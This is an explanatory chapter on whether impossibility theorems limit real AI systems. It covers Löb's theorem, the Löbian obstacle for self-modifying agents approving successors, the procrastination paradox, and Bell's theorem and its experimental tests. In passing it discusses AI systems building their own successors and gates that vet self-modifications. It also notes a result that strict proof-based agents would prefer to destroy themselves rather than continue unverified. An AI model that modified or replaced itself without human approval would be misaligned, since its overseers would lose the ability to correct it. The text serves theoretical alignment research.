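# When impossibility theorems about idealized agents constrain real AI systems

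## Impossibility theorems, formal agents and self-trust

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no one can reach a stated goal under stated assumptions. Several such theorems concern agents that reason about themselves. Roughly, an agent that acts only on proof cannot establish that its own reasoning is reliable, approve a successor as powerful as itself, or check every possible change to its own program. These results are about mathematical objects, and the practical question is when they limit an AI system that someone could build.

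The question matters more now that AI systems do much of the work of building AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's codebase. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, relays the estimate sceptically, noting that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the most useful evidence. The next step would be a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company has not reached that point and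 may never reach it, but it could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveys the research and finds systems that modify themselves, keep the useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them, but no unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement so far.

In many current systems, an agent proposes an update (a code patch, a rewritten prompt, a new set of model weights) and an automatic gate, such as a test suite or a second model that scores the result, accepts or rejects it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the general case, no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Suppose the current agent is a program that outputs 0 on a certain input, and an improvement is any program that outputs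 1 on that input. Now consider a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the candidate, it has accepted a program that is not an improvement, and if it rejects the candidate, it has rejected one that is. Such a candidate exists for every gate because Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.

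Theorems of this type have to assume a great deal, so they do not by themselves show that safe self-improvement is mathematically impossible.

### What an impossibility theorem rests on

In *No-Go Theorems*, the philosopher of science Dardashti (2021) identifies five elements in such results: a goal, physical assumptions, a mathematical structure that represents those assumptions, a framework for the derivation (a particular theory, a model, or pure mathematics), and sometimes background assumptions. The background assumptions play no part in the derivation but have strong independent support. A no-go result exists when the physical assumptions, represented in that structure, have a consequence within the framework that contradicts the goal or the background assumptions.

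Bell's theorem, from the foundations of quantum mechanics, has all five. The goal is a theory that explains measurement results by hidden facts about particles, meaning facts that quantum mechanics does not describe. The main physical assumption is factorisability, which means roughly that, given the hidden facts, the result at one detector does not depend on what happens at a distant one. The mathematical structure is ordinary probability theory, and the framework is a generic model of the experiment that leaves out the detailed dynamics. Bell derived an inequality from these. The background assumptions are the well-confirmed predictions of quantum mechanics, which violate the inequality.

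Physicists must therefore give something up, but the contradiction does not determine what. They can give up hidden variables or reject factorisability. Jon Jarrett split factorisability into two weaker conditions in 1984, which makes it possible to reject only one of them. Physicists can also allow probabilities that break the usual axioms, such as negative ones. The framework can change too, as when Itamar Pitowsky recast the inequalities as a purely mathematical test of whether a set of numbers can be classical probabilities. Dardashti argues that the choice depends on how well supported each element is, and that people with different commitments will reasonably choose differently. He thinks the mathematical structure especially gets too little scrutiny, because evidence bears on it so weakly. The Coleman–Mandula theorem, on combining symmetries in particle physics, failed to block supersymmetry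 for this reason. Dardashti advises treating a new no-go theorem first as a list of approaches to try. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023), which concerns a theorem in quantum field theory, similarly argues for reading such results as guidance on how to reach the goal by other means.

The scheme carries over to agents if the "physical" assumptions are reworded as premises about what the system is and does. For the gate theorem, the goal is a gate that accepts every improvement and nothing else. The premises are that the gate always halts, that any program may be a candidate, including one that runs the gate, and that the score depends only on a program's behaviour. The mathematical structure is the computable functions, and the framework is the pure theory of computation, which doesn't model any laboratory's training process. Someone who wants a trustworthy gate can look for a way around the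 theorem in any of these.

Dardashti contrasts mathematicians, who seldom disagree about what an impossibility proof implies, with physicists and philosophers, who have argued for decades over single no-go theorems. The disputes arise where the mathematics has to represent something in the world. This matters for theorems about agents because Löb's theorem, which the next part of this section states, is settled mathematics, but the claim that an AI system cannot trust its successor is not mathematical, and no proof about formal systems can establish it by itself.

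### Formal agents and the theories they reason in

A formal agent is a mathematically defined decision-maker. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes research on the kind most relevant here, agents that take an action only if they can prove that it will satisfy a particular condition. For example, such an agent could be a program that checks possible proofs one by one until it finds one ending in "if I take action a, the goal holds", and then takes action a.

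The agent needs a theory to prove anything. A theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule, and a machine can check whether a sequence is a proof. The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and induction on the natural numbers. Logicians write T ⊢ φ for "the theory T proves the sentence φ" and T ⊬ φ for "T does not prove φ".

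A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so an agent reasoning in one could "prove" that any action meets its goal. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. An agent that acts on proofs depends on soundness, which is stronger than consistency because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

Sentences of arithmetic are about numbers, and proofs are strings of symbols, so a theory T needs a translation to express facts about its own proofs. Gödel showed how to assign a code number to every formula and every sequence of formulas. Whether the sequence with code n is a proof in T of the sentence with code m is then a computable relation between two numbers, which arithmetic can express. "T proves φ" becomes the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that codes a proof in T of φ", usually abbreviated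 □φ. This is easy to confuse with T ⊢ φ, which is a statement about T from outside the theory. □φ is a sentence in T's own language, which T may or may not be able to prove.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let ⊥ stand for some plainly false sentence such as 0 = 1. The consistency of T, expressed in T's own language, is then ¬□⊥: no proof in T ends in 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, concerns this sentence. If T is consistent, has axioms that a machine can recognise, and contains enough arithmetic, then T cannot prove its own consistency:

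T ⊬ ¬□⊥

For example, if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, as practically everyone assumes, then it does not prove that no proof in PA ends in 0 = 1.

The argument uses a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G". Gödel's first theorem shows that a consistent T cannot prove G. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside T, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains, so T proves "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove "T does not prove G". It would then prove the equivalent sentence G, which a consistent theory cannot do.

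The theorem also yields a theory that is consistent but unsound. Since PA does not prove its own consistency, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" creates no contradiction, even though the axiom is false. An agent reasoning in the enlarged theory would prove that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually stop, when in fact it would run forever.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, goes further. One might expect a good theory to prove, of each sentence φ, that if T proves φ then φ is true. In symbols this is □φ → φ, and logicians call it a reflection principle. It is the closest a theory of this kind can come to stating its own soundness, because its language has no way to define truth for all its sentences at once. Löb's theorem determines exactly which cases T can prove:

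If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove that its proof of φ would be trustworthy only if it can already prove φ. Goodstein's theorem illustrates this. It states that every number sequence in a certain family eventually reaches 0. Mathematicians have proved it, but only by methods that go beyond PA. Since PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, Löb's theorem implies that PA also cannot prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem is true".

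Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Then T + ¬φ is consistent, because T does not prove φ. T + ¬φ also proves ¬□φ, the statement that T does not prove φ, which amounts to the consistency of T + ¬φ. So a consistent theory proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem. Conversely, substituting ⊥ for φ in Löb's theorem gives Gödel's theorem.

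*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts this in terms of trust. One theory trusts another about φ if it proves "if the other theory proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, a theory can trust itself about φ only if it already proves φ. A formal agent can still check the steps of a proof it is given and use the conclusion. But it cannot argue in advance that whatever it proves tomorrow will be true, so it cannot approve tomorrow's actions on that basis. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies this to a machine considering changes to its own source code. Such a machine cannot affirm the soundness even of the reasoning it used before the change. The same difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle when it applies to a successor that reasons in the same theory.

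Both theorems are narrower than their popular versions. They concern what a particular theory can prove, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against reading "unprovable in T" as "unprovable by any convincing argument". Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936, using a form of induction that PA itself does not justify. The results also depend on how the sentence □φ expresses provability. J. Barkley Rosser devised an alternative that picks out the same provable sentences, provided the theory is consistent, and with Rosser's version a theory can prove its own "consistency". Few logicians would find such a proof reassuring, but a theory's proof of its own consistency in the ordinary sense would not be very reassuring either, since an inconsistent theory can also prove its own consistency. The more serious limitation is that a weaker theory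 cannot prove the consistency of a stronger one. For example, PA cannot prove the consistency of the set theory in which mathematicians formalise most of their work.

### When a theorem transfers

A theorem transfers to a real system when its assumptions, or weaker ones that still yield the conclusion, are true of that system. This definition follows a distinction that Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, draws about Bell's theorem and related theorems. Some of these are striking as results about what kind of theory could replace quantum mechanics, but they don't limit what classical machines that people can build are able to reproduce. The proof is the same in both settings, but the goal and the constraints on reaching it are different.

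In the simplest case, a program that prints theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA) one after another, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies without modification. If PA is consistent, the program will never print the sentence that expresses PA's consistency, on any hardware. Limits on memory and time only reduce the number of theorems it prints.

Sometimes a system violates one of a theorem's assumptions, but a version with weaker assumptions still applies. The gate in the theorem of Moser and colleagues is deterministic and never errs, whereas a real gate may use random numbers and make mistakes. They show that the impossibility still holds for a randomised gate that always halts and errs on any candidate with probability at most one third. A deterministic program could simulate every possible run of the gate's coin flips, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and go with the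 majority, which would give the perfect gate already proved impossible. The theorem no longer applies if the developers cap how long they evaluate each candidate and consider only a fixed number of candidates. Checking them all will then find an improvement whenever the list contains one, and will never return a false one. However, "improvement" now means a higher score within the cap, and Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises that score while the true score falls, so passing the check does not guarantee a real improvement.

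The remaining possibility is that the theorem offers only an analogy. Suppose a language model reads some test results and outputs "accept". Its verdict is not a theorem of any theory, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* observed in 2014 that AI's recent successes had come from moving away from logic and towards statistical learning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not arise for agents that reason probabilistically, though he did not show that such agents preserve their properties through change. The analogy still shapes current work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Löbian obstacle as forbidding full certification of a successor, and requires only approximate trust over a bounded period in its own design. Used this way,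 the theorem can motivate a design choice, but it does not prove anything about the resulting system. A model might well be a poor judge of its own successor, but the evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere, such as experiments.

Telling these cases apart requires looking closely at what the theorem assumes. Some of the assumptions are in the proof itself, where they are easy to miss, and Dardashti counts approximations and limits among them. The next section derives the Löbian obstacle in full. Each of the seven sections after it examines one thing such a theorem depends on: its goal, premises, mathematical structure, exactness, use of infinite limits, scope, or isolation from outside input. Each of these seven sections ends with a question to ask of any impossibility theorem about agents.

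## The Löbian obstacle step by step

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff derived the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They studied agents that rewrite themselves or build other agents to act in their place, and asked when the first agent's properties survive in all the later ones. An agent whose properties persist in this way is said to tile, like a pattern repeated across a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, tiling among agents that share the same axioms requires the first agent to trust the later ones by proving that whatever they conclude will be true, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that proof.

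### What the first agent has to prove

The agent reasons in a theory T and has a goal G. It takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action achieves G. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent builds one only if it can prove in T that doing so achieves G.

Suppose the successor follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Write Good(b) for the sentence "action b achieves G". The agent can read the successor's source code, and from the code it can prove, for any action b:

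If the successor takes b, then T proves Good(b).

To approve the successor, however, it needs a slightly different statement:

If the successor takes b, then Good(b).

The missing link is the sentence "if T proves Good(b), then Good(b)", or in symbols:

□Good(b) → Good(b)

A person who trusts T assumes this link without noticing, but the agent has to prove it. The link is an instance of the reflection principle from the previous section. The agent doesn't know which action the successor will choose or what problems it will face, so it needs an instance for every sentence the successor might rely on. The full collection, with one instance for each sentence φ of the language, is the soundness schema for T.

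No consistent theory of the relevant kind proves its own soundness schema. Substituting ⊥ for φ in the schema gives □⊥ → ⊥, which amounts to T's consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that T cannot prove this if T is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, note that one can extend ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with the soundness schema for the extended theory itself. But the extended theory is inconsistent, so an agent using it could justify any successor.

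The remaining option is for the successor to use a weaker theory. If the successor reasons in T′, the agent only needs to prove "if T′ proves Good(b), then Good(b)", which it can do in a stronger theory T. For example, T′ could be Peano arithmetic (PA), and T could be PA plus the soundness schema for PA. The successor faces the same problem one level down, so its own successor needs an even weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares point out that in the simplest scheme of this type, an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times.

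### Why Löb's theorem holds

The theorem answered a question that the logician Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether the theory proves a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it does. At a referee's suggestion, he stated the more general result that the theory proves every sentence φ for which it proves □φ → φ.

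At the referee's suggestion, Löb also used the method to produce a paradox in ordinary language. Let A be any claim, for instance that the moon is made of cheese, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, A is true as well." Suppose B is true. B says that if it is true, A is true, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, A is true. But that is what B says, so B is true, and therefore the moon is made of cheese. Unlike the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), the argument never uses the word "not".

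The proof of the theorem runs along the same lines with "T proves" in place of "is true". It needs three facts about provability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives as the Löb conditions:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A. A proof is something a machine can check, and T can reproduce the check.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If an implication and its first half both have proofs, so does its second half.
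- T proves □A → □□A. This is the first condition, carried out inside T.

Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences produces the counterpart of B, a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Now suppose T proves □φ → φ. We want to show that T proves φ.

1. From the equivalence, T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ).
2. The first two conditions turn this into a statement about provability: T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
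3. By the third condition T also proves □ψ → □□ψ, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. T proves □φ → φ by supposition. So it proves □ψ → φ.
5. T proves that □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ. So it proves ψ.
6. By the first condition T proves □ψ, and step 4 then gives φ.

The argument assumes nothing about T's reliability until step 4, which introduces the premise that T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ". Two lines later T has proved φ, and no step depends on what φ says.

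Löb's theorem is useful in other settings. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates when it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate. Let C be the sentence "both programs cooperate", for two FairBots playing each other. If PA proves C, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate. PA can prove this implication, □C → C, from the programs' source code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves C, and the programs do cooperate. PA can prove the implication here because finding the proof causes the programs to cooperate. A proof that an action is safe generally has no effect on whether the action is safe, so the agent can't establish the implication in the same way.

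The same problem arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, satisfy the same three conditions when □ is read as "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". Many of these logics also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, which is □A → A for every A. If the agent can form self-referential sentences, Löb's argument then proves every A. Even the weaker assumption that an agent never believes a contradiction makes such a logic inconsistent.

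### A successor at the dam

To see where the agent gets stuck, suppose it controls the spillway gate of a reservoir, and its goal is to keep tomorrow's flood from overtopping the dam. The gate has settings from 0 (closed) to 100 (fully open). A long but definite calculation determines tomorrow's inflow, so whether a setting is safe is a mathematical fact. Say that any setting of 40 or above is safe, and that water would overtop the dam if the gate were closed.

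The agent is considering a successor that searches for proofs faster, which might save water by finding a lower setting that is still safe. The successor has the structure that Fallenstein and Soares use in their version of the derivation. One component, the suggester, proposes an action and a proof that the action is acceptable. Another component checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the successor takes the action. Otherwise it takes a default action, which here is to open the gate fully. Nobody has to trust the suggester, because the successor never acts on a suggestion without a valid proof.

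The agent now tries to prove in T that the dam will be safe with this successor in charge. It can show from the source code that the successor will either open the gate fully or choose a setting that T proves safe. It has already proved that opening the gate fully is safe. It can also handle a setting of 60, since it can do that calculation itself.

Setting 0 causes the trouble. The agent can calculate that closing the gate would be a disaster, so T proves "setting 0 is not safe". The successor will close the gate only if it finds a proof in T of "setting 0 is safe". To rule out the successor closing the gate, the agent must prove in T that no such proof exists. But T already proves the opposite sentence, so it contains such a proof if and only if it is inconsistent. The agent would therefore have to prove in T that T is consistent, which is impossible if T is consistent. The agent rejects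 the successor because it cannot rule out that T is inconsistent and that the suggester will find a proof that setting 0 is safe.

For an agent that reasons in PA, almost everyone would find this reason absurd, and the agent itself relies on T whenever it acts on a proof.

An agent that leaves its code unchanged faces the same obstacle, because the model of Fallenstein and Soares formally treats this decision as choosing an identical successor. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a research workshop, concludes that most proof-based agents with a strict safety requirement would prefer to destroy themselves, because they cannot prove that they will be safe if they carry on. The summary also describes a problem with trusting past proofs. Suppose an agent proves a difficult sentence φ, runs short of memory and writes φ in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it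 can infer that it proved φ (□φ), but it can't conclude φ from this, so it has to prove φ again.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also affects the best-known design for a provably self-improving program, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. This machine can rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. In Moser and colleagues' terms, it is a gate that accepts only changes that come with proofs. A Gödel machine cannot prove the consistency of a successor that checks proofs in the same theory. It also has trouble showing that any rewrite is strictly better than making no change. If its theory were inconsistent, the unmodified machine might accept any policy, which by luck could be the best one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that the rewrite is strictly better.

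### The Vingean principle

The gate has only 101 settings, so the agent could check every one in advance and list the safe ones. It would still have to show that the successor will choose a setting from the list. It could do so by simulating the successor's whole search to see which setting comes out, or by writing the list into the successor's code. Either method would work at this dam without the agent having to trust anything the successor proves.

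The reply fails when the successor is supposed to be better than the agent at finding good actions, which is usually the reason for building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this research took place, gives the argument in *New report* (2015), its announcement of a paper on the subject by Fallenstein and Soares. An agent that could predict in detail what its smarter successor will do would already be as smart as the successor, so an agent must reason about a smarter successor abstractly. This is called the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to foresee what minds smarter than their own would do.

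Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, illustrates the principle with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know what moves it would make. If they had been able to work out the moves in their heads, they could have played at that level without a computer. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would be effective at it. They could therefore approve the design without approving each move.

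The usual model of a rational agent leaves out the problem of reasoning about a cleverer successor. An agent that maximises expected utility by backward induction starts from the last possible decision, works out the best choice in every situation that could arise there, and then works back to the present. It has computed everything its later versions will do before it makes its first move, so no later version can be cleverer than the first. Fallenstein and Soares turned to formal proof because a proof can cover a whole class of actions without listing them. For example, someone can prove that a program never divides by zero without knowing what numbers it will output.

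Löb's theorem becomes relevant because of that generality. If the agent cannot check the successor's actions individually, it has to prove one statement about all of them, that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* likewise distinguishes endorsing one judgement of a second agent from endorsing every judgement it might make, and it presents systems that weaken the trust required. The agent could prove some instances of the statement by checking particular actions, but it did not need help with those.

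The principle is a claim about what successors are for, not a theorem. It has little force when a successor does the same work as the agent on cheaper hardware, or when its actions are few enough to check. It has the most force in the kind of recursive self-improvement that worries people, where each version is expected to find things the previous one would have missed.

### The procrastination paradox

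The trouble comes from too little trust, so the natural remedy is to make the agent more trusting. In a 2013 note, Yudkowsky described how this can go wrong, and Fallenstein and Soares give an informal and a formal version of the problem.

Suppose an agent's only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button, or do nothing and face the same situation at the next step, with its code unchanged. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a valid argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed in either case, so it can do nothing now. It repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button.

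In the formal version, pressing the button is the default action and has value 1. Doing nothing is worth whatever the agent's next choice is worth. To justify doing nothing, the agent must prove that this value is at least 1. Its next choice will be either the default, which is worth 1, or an alternative that T proves to be worth at least 1. If T includes its own soundness schema, the agent can conclude from the existence of such a proof that the alternative is worth at least 1. This completes the agent's proof that doing nothing is justified, so it waits.

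Each agent in the sequence relies on the next one to press the button, and no agent is last. If the button had to be pressed by Friday, the agent on Friday could not pass the job on. If pressing it later were worth less, an agent could not show that waiting was as good as acting. The example is therefore somewhat special, and a reader may reasonably doubt that any real system has to pursue a goal forever with complete indifference to timing. But it does show that an agent using the schema can reach a plainly bad decision through reasoning that looks sensible at every step.

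If the same agent uses plain ZFC, without the schema, it can no longer prove that waiting is acceptable, so it falls back on the default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The agent acts because it cannot trust its successor, the same inability that made the agent at the dam look absurd. Any proposal to remove the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back, and some have failed. One early proposal, known as Marcello's Waterfall after Herreshoff, lets an unlimited series of agents trust one another, but according to *Vingean Reflection* they put off their goal forever. Other designs avoid both problems but have drawbacks. In one, the agent has to modify itself at every step, and in another, it trusts an exact copy of itself for only some of its goals.

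*A simple model of the Löbstacle* calls trust in oneself and one's successors "necessary but tricky". Without this trust, an agent cannot rule out that its successor will do something terrible, as in the dam example, but an agent with too much of it can wait for its successor to do what the agent should have done itself.

### What the obstacle assumes

Nobody in this debate expects real AI systems to act only on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares call the assumption unrealistic but give two reasons for starting from it. First, logic is poorly suited to reasoning about the physical world but well suited to reasoning about source code, so a self-improving system would probably use it if it needed very high confidence in some property of its next version. Second, they expect many of the same difficulties to arise in systems that do not use proofs.

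The first reason is plausible, though it covers only properties that someone can state exactly. One good example supports the second. A system that replaced proofs with probabilities, in the hope of avoiding the obstacle, had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The informal argument about the button also supports it, because that argument requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning, whatever form the reasoning takes. But this evidence about the paradox doesn't show that an agent without proofs would be unable to approve a successor, which is what people usually mean when they cite the obstacle as a limit on self-improvement.

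In Dardashti's terms, the goal is an agent that approves successors as powerful as itself, and the mathematical structure is a formal theory with a sentence □φ for each sentence φ. The case against reaching that goal, generation after generation, depends on these assumptions:

1. **Trust means proof.** The agent trusts a successor only if it can prove in advance that what the successor concludes is true. Test results, a long record of good decisions and the opinion of every living logician that PA is consistent all count for nothing.

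2. **Action needs proof.** Without a proof that an action meets its standard, the agent does not take it, apart from any default its designers have built in. Building a successor falls under the same rule, and the successor follows the rule too. An agent that could build a successor on a reasonable expectation of success would not need the soundness schema.

3. **The theory contains enough arithmetic.** It must be able to describe its own proofs and satisfy the three Löb conditions. This takes much less than PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is sufficient for a theory to have induction for formulas whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds, together with an axiom that 2 to the power x exists for every number x. A system that has no theory at all, in the sense of axioms and rules of proof, does not meet the condition.

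4. **Belief is all-or-nothing.** The agent either has a proof or has nothing, so it cannot be 99.9% confident that T is sound and act on that. Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not arise for probabilistic agents, which Demski and colleagues report, is about this assumption.

5. **Proofs may have any length.** The sentence □φ says that some proof of φ exists, however long. The agent at the dam must therefore exclude every possible proof that closing the gate is safe, including proofs with more symbols than there are atoms in the universe, which no successor could ever find or check.

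6. **Successors continue without end.** Löb's theorem already rules out a single successor with the same theory, but an agent that needed only a known number of rewrites could start with a strong enough theory and use a weaker one each time. The descent becomes a serious defect when nobody can say how many rewrites there will be. The procrastination paradox depends on the same assumption, because the last agent in a finite series would have to press the button.

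7. **Nothing outside the agent checks it.** The agent must settle the whole question beforehand, using only its own theory. The derivation has no place for an engineer who watches the water level and can override the gate, or for a second program that reasons from different axioms and can veto the successor's choices one at a time.

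## Whether the goal ruled out is the goal wanted

An impossibility theorem rules out one exactly stated goal, and the people who cite it often want something slightly different. The difference can matter a lot. For example, Bell's theorem shows that no locally causal theory can produce certain statistics, which experiments have confirmed occur in nature. Yet two ordinary computers can produce the same statistics if a cable lets them communicate.

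### Bell's theorem and its tests

The version of the theorem that experimenters use concerns two distant boxes. In each trial, a random bit picks one of two settings for each box, and each box outputs +1 or −1. Suppose that hidden facts, which the boxes have shared since they were together, fix what each box would output under either setting. Write A and A′ for the first box's two outputs, and B and B′ for the second's. Now consider the quantity

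A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, it is the other way round. The whole expression is therefore always 2 or −2. Nobody can measure all four outputs in one trial, but over many trials one can estimate the average of each product, and combine the averages:

S = ⟨AB⟩ + ⟨AB′⟩ + ⟨A′B⟩ − ⟨A′B′⟩

S is an average of 2s and −2s, so it lies between −2 and 2. This is the CHSH inequality, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published it in 1969. *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) gives much the same derivation and explains that physicists needed it because Bell's original inequality assumed perfect correlations, which no real experiment delivers. The derivation assumes locality by using the same B in ⟨AB⟩ and ⟨A′B⟩. If the first box's setting could affect the second box, B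 could change with that setting, and S could be as high as 4.

Quantum mechanics predicts a violation without any such message. Each box can hold one particle of an entangled pair and measure its spin along a direction given by the setting. For pairs in the singlet state, the average product of the outputs is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. If the first box uses 0° and 90° and the second uses 45° and −45°, the directions are 45° apart in three of the four combinations and 135° apart in the last, so S is −2√2, or about −2.83. No quantum state gives a larger violation.

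Experiments from 1972 onwards found violations, but for decades they all left loopholes. *Addressing Local Realism through Bell Tests at Colliders* (2025) defines a loophole as a class of local models that an experiment fails to exclude. For example, if the boxes are too close together, one might signal to the other in time to affect its result, and if the detectors miss many particles, the ones they catch may be a misleading sample.

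Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes at once. Each of their boxes held a single electron in a diamond chip, and the two laboratories stood 1,280 metres apart in Delft. Each side picked its random setting and finished reading out its electron within the 4.27 microseconds that light takes to cover that distance. A third station between the laboratories recorded photons from both electrons to identify the attempts that had produced entanglement, and the team counted every one of those. In 220 hours they collected 245 trials and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. A local model would do this well at most 3.9% of the time, even if the boxes could remember all the earlier trials. That is fairly weak evidence by the standards of physics, but other groups got the same result with photons. Hensen,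 Kalb and colleagues (2016) also report a second run, which gave 2.35 ± 0.18, in *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond*.

The statistics are no longer in doubt. In *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*, Storz, Schär and colleagues (2023) connected two circuits through a 30-metre pipe cooled to within a twentieth of a degree of absolute zero. Their S was only 2.0747 ± 0.0033, but it came from more than a million trials, and the probability that a local model would produce a result at least this strong is below 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

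*Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* (2026) explains that "loophole-free" means the experimenters took care to meet every assumption in the derivation. They cannot control one of these, because a common cause in the distant past might link the hidden facts to the supposedly random settings. Physicists call this idea superdeterminism, and no experiment can exclude it. According to *Bell's go theorem* (2026), locality can also survive if a model drops the assumption that a single collection of underlying states serves all four combinations of settings, because local causality by itself then restricts nothing. With those reservations, the tests show that no locally causal theory of the usual kind describes nature.

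### A theory of nature and a machine

Now change the goal. Suppose someone wants a machine with no quantum parts that reproduces the singlet statistics for any two directions. Toner and Bacon (2003), in *The Communication Cost of Simulating Bell Correlations*, showed that two separate computers can do this if one sends the other a single bit per trial:

1. Before the trial, both computers receive the same two random directions, λ₁ and λ₂.
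2. The first computer receives its measurement direction m. It outputs −1 if m is within 90° of λ₁, and +1 otherwise.
3. It sends one bit, c. This is +1 if m is within 90° of both λ₁ and λ₂ or of neither, and −1 if it is within 90° of only one.
4. The second computer receives its direction n. It outputs +1 if n is within 90° of the direction λ₁ + cλ₂, and −1 otherwise.

The average product is −cos θ, so S reaches 2√2. Renner and Quintino (2022), in *The minimal communication cost for simulating entangled qubits*, extended the result to other entangled pairs, showing that one bit is enough for weakly entangled pairs and a three-valued message for any pair.

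This use of the bit is unattractive as physics. *The device-independent outlook on quantum physics* (2013) criticizes it as fine-tuning, since its only justification is that it gives the right answer. But an engineer who wants the right answer needs no other justification. Cuffaro builds the argument of *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* on this contrast. He distinguishes a theoretical context, where people ask whether a locally causal theory could describe nature and rightly dismiss theories that need a conspiracy, from a practical context, where they ask what someone could build. In the practical context, a designer may arrange any conspiracy that classical physics permits, and a machine is implausible only if it would take too many resources.

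Cuffaro argues that the two computers don't contradict Bell's theorem, because anyone who observes a correlation must first bring the two results together, by telephone or in person, and the bit has time to travel before then. Everything the computers did is therefore in the past of the combined result and counts as an ordinary local cause of it.

He illustrates the practical standard with a man called Ray, who insists that a sealed black box in an airport hangar is a quantum computer. A sceptic can answer with a blueprint for a classical machine that would behave the same way. If the blueprint requires only slightly more resources than a quantum computer would, the doubt is reasonable. If it requires exponentially more, Ray can dismiss the doubt, because nobody could have built the classical machine.

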